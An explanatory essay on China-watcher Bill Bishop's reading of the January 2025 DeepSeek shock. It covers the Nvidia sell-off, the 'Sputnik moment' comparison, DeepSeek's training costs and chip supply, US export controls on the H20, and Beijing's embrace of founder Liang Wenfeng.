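# Bill Bishop on DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment" debate of January 2025

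## The DeepSeek shock and Bishop's first reading of it

Bill Bishop writes Sinocism, a subscription newsletter on Chinese politics and policy. On 27 January 2025, US technology shares plunged because DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released models that rivalled the best American ones and seemed to cost far less. Several commentators were calling this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that in 1957 made Americans fear they had fallen behind. In a few paragraphs in Sinocism that day, Bishop gave his views on the market, DeepSeek's costs and chips, US export policy and the company's decision to give its work away.

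Bishop's background is in China and financial journalism, not computing. Ben Thompson, whose newsletter Stratechery covers the technology business, introduced him to readers as an entrepreneur and former media executive who had lived and worked in China for more than a decade. Bishop co-founded the financial news site MarketWatch.com in the late 1990s, started Sinocism in 2012 and moved from Beijing to Washington in 2015. He has also written the China Insider column for the New York Times's DealBook and a weekly China newsletter for Axios. He reads Chinese fluently, and Sinocism summarises both Chinese and American reports. Thompson valued the summaries but wanted more of Bishop's own opinions, which Bishop has more room to give on Sharp China, the weekly podcast he presents with Andrew Sharp.

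### DeepSeek and its models

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, who ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. He had been collecting Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021, as Charles Mok recounted in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. The Hangzhou-based company hired new graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities and let them choose much of their own work. Liang said he aimed to build artificial general intelligence, a machine able to understand and learn tasks as a person does. He thought Chinese firms had grown too used to following others and lacked confidence and organisation rather than money. DeepSeek's earlier model, V2, set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in mid-2024, well before the company's prices affected Wall Street.

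V3, released in December 2024, is a general language model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released on 20 January 2025, is a reasoning model. It writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, which helps most with mathematics, code and logic. Mok put V3 level with GPT-4o and R1 level with o1, OpenAI's corresponding models. R1 was about 90% cheaper than o1 and nearly twice as fast, although OpenAI's o1 Pro still gave better answers. DeepSeek also published R1's weights (its trained parameters) under the permissive MIT licence, as Yasir Atalan noted in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, so anyone could download and change the model.

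The writer Kenan Malik was less impressed, arguing in *DEEPSEEK AND THE NOT-SO-SPUTNIK MOMENT* (2025) that R1 was no technical advance on existing models and made things up just as they did. He cited an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims in response to 30% of the questions and gave no answer to 53%. Ten leading chatbots made false claims in response to 40% and gave no answer to 22%, so DeepSeek's failed more often overall. Malik attributed its high rate of non-answers to Chinese censorship.

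### From the release to the crash

R1 came out on a Monday, and for the rest of that week it drew attention mainly within the industry. Before the Lunar New Year, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they claimed could match or beat o1. The White House announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Within days, investors had seen both the industry's largest spending plan to date and a model suggesting that much of such spending might be unnecessary. Nvidia, whose chips train and run most advanced models, still closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January.

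Over the weekend, the news reached a wider public. Andrew Sharp, Bishop's co-host, said he was getting questions from friends who worked outside technology and knew nothing about AI. DeepSeek's app topped Apple's free app chart in the United States and 51 other countries.

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell to $118.51 (Athrappully, 2025, *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*). The fall of nearly 17% cut the company's value by about $589 billion (*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025), the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10% (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*). President Trump told House Republicans that day that DeepSeek was a "wake-up call" for American industry, but also a positive development,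 since companies might now get the same result for less money. On Tuesday Nvidia rose by about 9%, recovering a little over two-fifths of Monday's loss.

DeepSeek's good, cheap model directly threatened Nvidia, which sells the chips used to make such models, because investors had expected demand for those chips to keep growing. Models had improved in a fairly regular way as developers enlarged them and fed them more data and computing power, a pattern the industry calls scaling laws. If this was the only way to improve models, every serious competitor would have to buy more chips each year, and Nvidia's share price already reflected years of such buying. DeepSeek had reached a similar level mainly through efficiency. In RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts identified two things that the market had not priced in: competitive models needed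 less computing power than investors had thought, and American AI companies faced stiffer Chinese competition.

Within days, several people pointed out a gap in the argument. Chip sales depend on both how much computing each task takes and how many tasks people want done. If each answer takes a tenth as much computing as before, Nvidia sells fewer chips when people ask for five times as many answers, and more when they ask for twenty times as many. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource raises total consumption of it. Both Mok and Atalan at CSIS invoked it. Nobody could say in January 2025 which outcome would follow, because no one had yet measured demand for AI at the new prices.

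### The Sputnik comparison

Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, called the unveiling of DeepSeek's model a "Sputnik moment", and the phrase stuck. According to *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, in Engelsberg Ideas, he was expressing a Western fear that China had caught up in AI or even gone ahead. The comparison also has a hopeful side. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, published on the website of Andreessen's own firm, Rampell (2025) recalled that the satellite did little except beep, yet it prompted a crash programme that put Americans on the Moon by 1969. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, used the phrase on the Senate floor within days (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*).

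The journalist Fareed Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, thought the episode was in some ways bigger than the original Sputnik moment. Sputnik was a contest between two state space programmes, and few people in 1957 believed the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one. DeepSeek was a private company that had succeeded cheaply in what Zakaria considered the most important technology for the future, despite years of American efforts to hold China back. He acknowledged that its real costs, its use of American models in training and any hidden government help were uncertain.

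Roberts saw few meaningful parallels between DeepSeek and Sputnik. Sputnik revealed a Soviet lead, whereas little about DeepSeek suggested that China was outcompeting the United States in advanced AI. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques, and because the models were open, they could build on the rest with far more computing power. He could imagine a real Sputnik moment happening in two ways. China might spread cheap, adequate AI through its economy until Americans slowly realised they had backed the wrong strategy, or Chinese researchers might get ahead with a different kind of AI, such as systems modelled on the brain.

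Atalan first objected that the Soviet satellite owed little to American expertise, while DeepSeek ran on American-designed chips and drew on shared research. He also thought a single launch was a poor model for a contest in which each side keeps improving on the other's published work. He concluded that this was "not a Sputnik moment, yet", but warned that the next Chinese advance might be one. Sharp compared DeepSeek's openness to the Russians reaching space and then explaining in detail how they did it. He still saw similarities to 1957 and welcomed the blow to American complacency. Malik thought the comparison revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek, whose real effect, in his view, was on the economics of AI. He suspected that if the same model had come from an American university, people would have praised it without any global tumult.

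Much of this disagreement depends on what the comparison means. R1 matched o1 but remained behind o1 Pro, so the critics had the stronger case if it means that a rival has moved ahead. Andreessen and Schumer had the stronger case if it means that a rival's feat has changed how a country thinks about itself. Liu and Widder, who compared official and public discussion of DeepSeek in both countries, found that the frame outlasted the model. Each big Chinese release since, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, has revived the question of who is winning. American officials took DeepSeek's efficiency as a reason to build more, and faster. This resembles the American reaction to Sputnik in 1957, though Malik could fairly reply that a neurosis would produce the same reaction.

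### What Bishop wrote on the day

Bishop published his 27 January issue just before the Spring Festival holiday, and the next regular issue was not due until 5 February. The free summary of the 27 January issue begins with DeepSeek and does not use the word "Sputnik". In *DeepSeek deep sixes US tech stocks*, Bishop (2025) first addressed the market, writing, "The reaction looks overblown to me." He added that he does not give investment advice and that readers should not take his word for it. He credited DeepSeek's "world class engineers" with "some very good innovations" but doubted the widely quoted training cost of about $6 million.

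He ended the item with a joke, asking whose "black swan/grey rhino" list had included a Chinese company "possibly popping the US AI stock bubble". A black swan is an event with very large effects that almost nobody expects, and a grey rhino is a large, obvious danger that people neglect until it strikes. Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping, use the terms together when they warn officials about risk, so Bishop was applying Party vocabulary to Wall Street.

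The joke is in slight tension with the opening. Calling the sell-off overblown implies that prices fell too far, but a bubble implies that they were already too high. Both can be true if American AI shares were expensive and DeepSeek was a poor reason to sell them. Bishop did not spell this out, and by writing "possibly" he avoided committing himself.

Bishop comes closest to giving a reason for "overblown" in his comment on a statement Nvidia had issued that day, which he reproduced. Nvidia praised DeepSeek's work as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling" and listed three ways in which more computing improves a model. Pre-training is the first long stage of learning from huge quantities of text. Post-training then refines the model's behaviour. Test-time scaling happens during inference, when the finished model does more work on each question and so answers it better. A model produces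 text piece by piece, and every piece takes computation. One that writes 5,000 words of working before a 200-word answer generates 26 times as much text as one that answers directly. This is the basis for Nvidia's claim that inference needs large numbers of its chips. Its implied reply to the market was that a cheaply trained reasoning model could still need a lot of hardware once people used it.

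Nvidia had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Bishop presented it as his reading of the company's words ("I think they are saying"), not as his own forecast. He took Nvidia to mean that DeepSeek's approach to inference was so creative that it would drive still more demand for Nvidia chips such as the H20, a model for the Chinese market that he called the best inference chip available. That was generous to a chip Nvidia had scaled down to satisfy US export rules, though Mok also considered it capable of running frontier models. Bishop's reading also combines Nvidia's point that each answer takes extra computing with the Jevons argument that people want more answers when each one is cheap. The two effects reinforce each other, but either could occur without the other.

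Later that week, Bishop's *Sharp China* episode returned to DeepSeek's origins, the question of whether it had trained on OpenAI's outputs, and the range of reactions online.

### Was the reaction overblown?

Nvidia's share price, the obvious test, gives a messier answer than one might expect.

| Close | Nvidia share price | Compared with 24 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | $142.62 | |
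| 27 January 2025 | $118.51 | −17% |
| 20 November 2026 | $125.53 | −12% |
| Start of December 2026 | $154.57 | +8% |

Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion on the eve of the DeepSeek sell-off and roughly $5.6 trillion by early October 2026. It lost $2.6 trillion over the next seven weeks, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). The October figure comes from adding that loss back. *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the shares closed at $125.53 on 20 November, which meant that anyone who had bought just before the DeepSeek crash and held on was losing money.

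Cheap models had little to do with it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal, and news then broke that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was examining the company's accounting. When the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, the shares rose 31.48% in a day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). They stood at $154.57 at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average* (2026). That was only 8% above their price before the DeepSeek shock, and a couple of bad days could erase the difference.

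Chip sales are a better test, because the fear in January 2025 was that they would shrink. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103% on the year, which implies about $57 billion for the same quarter of 2025. Data centres, where AI models are trained and run, brought in $107.6 billion, up 110%. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that profit also roughly doubled, to $65.3 billion.

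These sales represent AI investment by a broad range of companies. Secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) attributes $60.1 billion of the quarter's data-centre revenue to the largest cloud operators and $47.5 billion, nearly three times the year before, to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses. Nvidia also raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in expectation of future demand, which may not materialise. Investors kept paying for scale, and Roberts had written at RUSI that DeepSeek would not prove a turning point if they did.

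All these figures come from Nvidia's accounts, which the regulator is examining, though an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing. The growth does not prove that DeepSeek caused any of it, but it does show that efficient models and soaring chip sales can coexist. Monday's sellers had doubted this, and the "overblown" judgement depended on it. Nvidia's latest forecast, about $130 billion for the following quarter, assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, so it includes nothing from the chip that Bishop named.

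If there was a bubble, DeepSeek did not pop it. AI shares fell sharply again on 4 December 2026. *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributed the fall to a possible delay to Nvidia's quarterly filing and doubts about OpenAI's revenue targets.

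## What DeepSeek spent and which chips it had

Bishop mentioned DeepSeek's costs only briefly, writing on 27 January that the company had "spent a lot more than the $6 million or so" that some people were quoting. He was right, though he gave no figure of his own. DeepSeek had published the $6 million figure as the cost of one training run, and much of the confusion that week came from people comparing it with the entire budgets of American companies.

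### The $6 million sum

The figure comes from the technical report that DeepSeek released with V3. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, one chip-hour being one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 for each:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

Nearly all of this went to pre-training, and the rest to later stages of training. For pre-training, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, which processed a trillion tokens (the words and parts of words into which a model divides text) every 3.7 days. That comes to about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.66 million for the 14.8 trillion in the training data.

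Many people found so small a number hard to believe. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* checked it against the amount of arithmetic involved. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts, and it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 23% of what DeepSeek's chips could theoretically have done in the hours it reported. Epoch AI called that rate unspectacular, found no evidence of underreporting, and thought the real mystery was why the run had cost so much. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately calculates 2.5 million chip-hours, starting from a general rule about how much text a model of V3's size should train on.

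Neither calculation is an audit, since outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens used to train it, as Dario Amodei pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American rival of DeepSeek, and had reason to dispute DeepSeek's figure, but he accepted it as stated.

DeepSeek disclosed that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a model to see how much it contributes. Interconnects corrected its article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* after a reader reminded it of this. The figure also excludes salaries, data collection and the purchase of the chips.

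In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, compare quoting $6 million as the total to treating one line of a product's bill of materials as the product's full cost. Their example is multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek technique that cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation by about 93%. A team spent several months developing it, and the $6 million doesn't include the cost of that work.

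### What R1 added

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 gave no training cost. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek left it out deliberately, because the true amount of computing would have shown that the company had more chips than its admirers supposed. Epoch AI guessed that the training cost was about $1 million.

In September, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with R1's training cost in its supplement. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the same breakdown. DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a forerunner that learned to reason by trial and error, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing examples took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed $2 per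 chip-hour. This was under a third of Epoch AI's guess, and the training used a quarter as many chips as V3, so the disclosure did not support the suspicion that DeepSeek was hiding a huge R1 run.

The $294,000 figure for training R1 led to a new round of misleading comparisons. A Reuters story, published by CTV News as *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, compared it with OpenAI chief Sam Altman's remark that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. But R1 is V3 with further training, so a fair comparison would use the combined cost of both runs, about $5.87 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained this and still put the total well below the tens of millions that rival models are thought to have cost. The $294,000 also excludes preparatory work. DeepSeek first tried its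 methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using A100s, an older Nvidia chip that it had not previously admitted to owning.

### Chips in the tens of thousands

Bishop's claim was about DeepSeek's spending, for which there are only outside estimates. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H100s, the full-strength version, and about 10,000 H800s. Most of the rest were presumably H20s, the only version Nvidia could still sell to Chinese companies in January 2025. DeepSeek shared the chips with Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any export controls.

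| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| V3's official training run | $5.576 million | DeepSeek |
| R1's additional training | $0.294 million | DeepSeek |
| Buying 50,000 Hopper chips | about $1 billion | Amodei |
| All servers | about $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |
| Running those servers | $944 million | Patel and colleagues |

The estimates are not fully independent, so if SemiAnalysis was wrong, the others probably were too. Amodei took his chip count from SemiAnalysis and said he could not be certain of it. In April 2025 a congressional committee put the number at over 60,000, which matches the sum of the SemiAnalysis figure and High-Flyer's A100s.

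Bishop's claim holds even if SemiAnalysis's estimate was far too high. Amodei's numbers imply a price of about $20,000 a chip, so the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would have cost some $41 million to buy. That is seven times the rental figure, and it excludes researchers' pay. Another company might be able to repeat the run from DeepSeek's published recipe for $6 million in rented chip time, but developing the recipe cost far more.

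Amodei also disputed the American figure in the comparison, saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model he considered better than V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was a factor of two behind the best American models of the previous year. Together, these estimates implied that V3 should cost about an eighth as much as those models. By this reckoning DeepSeek was at best on trend, and what was new was that a Chinese company was the first to achieve the expected cost reduction.

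That probably understates DeepSeek's efficiency. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, took 30.84 million chip-hours on the superior H100 and performed about as well as V3 or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). V3 needed one-eleventh of the hours. At least one very rich American company was therefore much less efficient than DeepSeek, and Bishop's praise for DeepSeek's "world class engineers" is consistent with his doubts about the cost.

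### The distillation allegations

A developer can also save money by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Those outputs, particularly worked solutions to hard problems, pass on some of the stronger model's ability, so the developer pays only for the outputs and a comparatively short training run. If DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models, it benefited from OpenAI's spending on training, which its own costs leave out. Its low costs would then not show that it could have reached the same level without a stronger model to learn from.

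Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained on data from OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues also thought part of DeepSeek's data came from those models, which would break OpenAI's terms of service.

DeepSeek denied the accusation in the material accompanying the Nature paper, saying it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek also told Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI.

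Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method suggested it worked well enough without OpenAI's outputs. Those attempts are better evidence than the rebuttal because they do not depend on DeepSeek's word. But they concern R1's reasoning, and most of the $5.87 million was spent on V3. DeepSeek has not released its training data, so outsiders cannot check how much of OpenAI's output V3 was trained on, or whether all of it was included by accident.

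### The "bottleneck" and the two readings of the controls

For Bishop, the best evidence on chips came from DeepSeek's own leaders. He quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Liang told Premier Li Qiang at a meeting on 20 January that American restrictions on advanced chips were still a bottleneck. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the meeting, but the remark fits what Liang had said in public. In an interview the previous year, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang complained to Li a week before much of the world took DeepSeek as proof that the controls did not work, though he may have exaggerated the shortage because he was talking to a premier.

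Bishop then asked whether the controls had failed, as industry and others argued, or had "not been stringent enough", as he was hearing from people with a national security background. He took neither side, writing only that the debate would be interesting to watch.

One argument that the export controls failed is that a Chinese company came close to the best American models just over two years after the United States restricted exports of its best AI chips in October 2022. The company did this partly by designing around the chip shortage. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* lists the techniques involved, including mixture of experts and calculation with less precise numbers, and concludes that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely halt such progress. The controls may also have strengthened the industry they were meant to hold back. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says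 they "turbocharged" China's drive to make its own technology.

Supporters of stricter rules could cite the chips DeepSeek used. Nvidia designed the H800 to fit the 2022 limits. It had the same computing power as the banned H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Washington banned the H800 too in October 2023, after Chinese companies had had several months to buy it. DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 on H800 clusters, and the A100s it used for preparatory work were probably the ones High-Flyer bought before there were any rules. By DeepSeek's account, the controls never stopped it from getting the chips it needed for these models. Patel and colleagues named the lag in the controls as the main reason DeepSeek had such a large cluster.

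Smuggling is harder to establish. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the export controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both statements could be true if DeepSeek owned H100s but trained its published models on other chips.

Amodei, who favoured stricter controls, argued that they had never been meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought a country might hide a billion dollars' worth of purchases but hardly a hundred billion, and he expected the most powerful systems of 2026 and 2027 to need millions of chips. This makes DeepSeek a poor test of the policy in either direction. It showed that a good laboratory with a moderate stock of legal chips could get close to the frontier. Nobody could answer the important question in January 2025, which was whether such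 a laboratory could stay close as the frontier became more expensive. The evidence about what had already happened favours the people Bishop was hearing from in national security, because the rules had allowed exports of the H800.

That view was also gaining ground in Congress. On 4 February, Bishop (2025) wrote in *US-China tariffs and export controls; Google in China trouble again* that DeepSeek's success and a "triumphalist narrative campaign" about the failure of the controls had sharpened the debate in Washington. He cited a letter from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, that called DeepSeek "an export control failure". They meant that the government should close loopholes and enforce the rules, the opposite of what the chip industry wanted.

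### The H20 forecast

Bishop made one prediction about policy, writing that he would "not be surprised" if DeepSeek's breakthroughs led the Trump administration to ban exports of the H20 to China. He wrote this right after interpreting Nvidia's statement. If DeepSeek's methods made Chinese companies want more H20s, Washington would have more reason to block the sales. The H20's hardware supports the idea that demand would rise. The chip is weak for training, but it has more memory than the H100 and moves data in and out of it faster, and Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek was already benefiting from this. Amodei called for a ban the same week.

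By April the prediction seemed to have failed. Bishop ended the headline of his 10 April issue, *Trade war whiplash; Central conference on work related to neighboring countries* (2025), with "No H20 ban". He cited an NPR report that the administration had dropped the planned ban after Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner with Trump and promised to invest in American data centres. Bishop asked whether a government with a coherent plan to contain China would back down in this way.

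The US government had not backed down. On 9 April officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April, along with an expected charge of up to $5.5 billion. The requirement stopped the sales, though it was not formally a ban. Bishop's January forecast had come true, although his newsletter was reporting the opposite at the time.

After blocking the H20, the administration agreed in the summer to license it, a reversal that NPR had reported too early. Rhodium Group saw this as an attempt to return to conditions before October 2022 and keep China dependent on American technology, but doubted it would work because Beijing was set on self-reliance. In December 2025, within a year of Bishop's forecast, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

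It is unclear whether DeepSeek caused the April decision, but it gave supporters of a ban a vivid example. On 16 April, in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the leaders of the House Select Committee on China announced findings that DeepSeek had reportedly used over 60,000 Nvidia chips and had trained on material taken unlawfully from American models. They accused Huang of having Nvidia design a chip to exploit a loophole in the 2023 rules, and demanded that the company account for its sales to China and Southeast Asia. Their report cannot have prompted the decision, because the committee published it a week after officials had notified Nvidia.

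When officials explained the restriction to Nvidia, they cited the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer and did not mention DeepSeek. Nvidia had also made more than a million of its China-specific chips in the nine months before the DeepSeek shock, enough to worry supporters of the controls even without R1. The summer reversal also counts against a strong causal claim, because DeepSeek was no less capable in July than in April. DeepSeek most likely made a restriction easier to argue for, but the timing depended on a trade war and on Huang's access to the president. Bishop correctly predicted the policy, although it lasted only about three months. The public record does not show that it was, as he put it, a "result of DeepSeek's breakthroughs".

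By November 2026 the United States was tightening its rules again, with new limits that threatened Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot AI usually leaves about six months between major releases, but it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Under this worst-case forecast, Liang's bottleneck would at least double the wait for a new model.

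Distillation may help Chinese laboratories make up some of the lost time. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents for a story that AsiaOne ran as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It found developers using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output, partly to offset the chip shortage. In 2025, DeepSeek denied doing this. Now that others are doing it, chip controls alone will hold Chinese laboratories back less than one would expect from the hardware figures. The United States has also begun to crack down on distillation.

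## Beijing's embrace of Liang Wenfeng

In Zhongnanhai, the compound in central Beijing where China's leaders work, Liang complained about the chip "bottleneck". According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, DeepSeek released R1 around noon on 20 January 2025, and Liang then left for a symposium with Premier Li Qiang. Officials must therefore have invited him before the public saw R1, and at least a week before American investors became alarmed.

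### The two symposiums

Li's symposium is part of the Chinese government's yearly routine. Each March the premier presents the government work report, which sets out goals and policies for the year, to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Beforehand he asks people from various professions to comment on a draft, and then the State Council, China's cabinet, discusses it. In 2025 the State Council did this on the first working day after the Spring Festival holiday, as Bishop (2025) reported in *Foreign leaders meet with Xi; US-China; Lu Shaye; Tesla; Modernization; DeepSeek*.

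Nine guests spoke at the 20 January meeting. Liang was the only one from a company that makes language models. The others included a senior banker, two robotics experts, a specialist in ancient books and a champion gymnast. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* took Liang's invitation as political recognition of DeepSeek's importance to Chinese AI. Robin Li, head of the search and AI company Baidu, had attended the equivalent meeting a year earlier.

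Xi Jinping's symposium with private entrepreneurs on 17 February was a rarer and more political event. Xi had held only two like it before, and Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* explains what prompted each. In November 2018, many entrepreneurs feared that the state was pushing private companies aside, and Xi told them they were "our own people". In July 2020, he wanted to restore confidence during the pandemic slump. The 2025 symposium had a similar purpose. Xi told the guests that their difficulties were temporary and could be overcome, and promised easier financing and action against unpaid bills and arbitrary fines. He also expected them to be patriotic, obey the law and contribute to "common prosperity", the Party's phrase for spreading wealth more widely.

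### How Bishop read the room

Bishop translated the official account of the meeting but was skeptical of its cheerful tone. In *Xi convenes private enterprise symposium; Wang Yi in Munich; Taiwan*, Bishop (2025) wrote, "This meeting should not be needed at all." He pointed to the private sector's difficulties, several years of damaged confidence, the economic downturn and the technology war with the United States. In his account, Xi was courting entrepreneurs because the leadership needed the most innovative private companies to help revive the economy and break through "technology chokeholds", the points at which foreign countries can cut off something China cannot yet make. On this view, DeepSeek was an obvious guest because it had made a good model despite a shortage of chips.

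Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, had been out of favour since 2020, when the authorities halted the stock market listing of his financial company, Ant Group. Ma did not speak at the symposium, but he sat in the front row and shook Xi's hand, which Bishop called "clear signs he has been rehabilitated". Bishop was less sure what this meant for Alibaba. He thought it was bad news for Baidu and the online retailer JD.com that their chief executives had not been invited. State television showed Liang sitting in the front row and shaking Xi's hand too, though he was not among the six speakers. Bishop called his rise, and DeepSeek's, "remarkable".

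This kind of reading works because the Party plans such meetings closely. Organisers choose the guests, the seating and the television footage, and places are limited. The speeches are usually too general to distinguish one company from another, so the staging can be more informative than the text. Lower officials watch for the same signals. After the 2018 symposium, Guangdong, Jiangsu and other provinces held their own meetings with entrepreneurs. A local official who has seen Xi greet Liang will probably be more willing to help DeepSeek.

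We can infer little from Liang's silence on 17 February, though, since the heads of Tencent and the battery maker CATL did not speak either, and he had already addressed the premier four weeks earlier. The six speakers came from different industries and five cities. If the organisers wanted that spread, they may have chosen the robot maker Unitree to represent Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is also based. We can infer little from JD.com's absence either, since the company still got into the most sought-after deal in Chinese AI, investing 3 billion yuan in DeepSeek in 2026.

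A friendly meeting is also a poor guide to policy. Less than four months after the July 2020 symposium, the authorities stopped Ant's listing, and they later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Bishop was relieved that Xi had not praised patriotic entrepreneurs by name, as he had in 2020, because several of those he named then had ended up "donating" their assets to the country and at least one had killed himself. Bishop was still waiting for "even more substantive policy measures" to back up the Party's change of tone. He sensibly used the method only to judge who was in favour that day.

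### The cost of official favour

ChinaTalk had warned in January that official attention was "double-sided". It could bring DeepSeek state-backed investment and government contracts, but also closer scrutiny and "golden shares", small state holdings with special powers over a company. The attention also took up Liang's time. He rarely gave interviews and liked to concentrate on research, yet he attended two leadership meetings in four weeks. DeepSeek had benefited from being left alone. Kevin Xu, speaking in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, pointed out that the company had no commercial strategy and could rely on the hedge fund next door for money.

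The staff soon faced restrictions too. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cites reports that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and had told headhunters to stop recruiting its employees. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. The government also told leading AI researchers across China to avoid travelling to the United States.

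Carnegie argues that these measures fit a pattern in which Beijing loosens its control of AI when it feels technologically behind and tightens it when it feels strong. During the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, Chinese firms dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. Then the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 revealed how far China had fallen behind in language models, while growth dropped to about 3%. Regulators responded by softening a draft rule that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output. R1 restored the leadership's confidence, so Carnegie expected it to want tighter control again. But the economy was still weak, which favored looser control, and Carnegie left open which influence would prove stronger.

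Bishop attributed the embrace to China's weakness, while Carnegie attributes the restrictions to its strength. Both could be right, since leaders worried about the economy could court DeepSeek and also guard it closely because its models were so good. Carnegie's cycle is harder to establish because it has changed direction only a few times since 2017, and Carnegie itself lists other reasons for the crackdown, including a campaign against inequality and the Party's centenary. The passport restrictions could also be explained without a cycle, since a government may guard valuable knowledge whether it feels ahead or behind.

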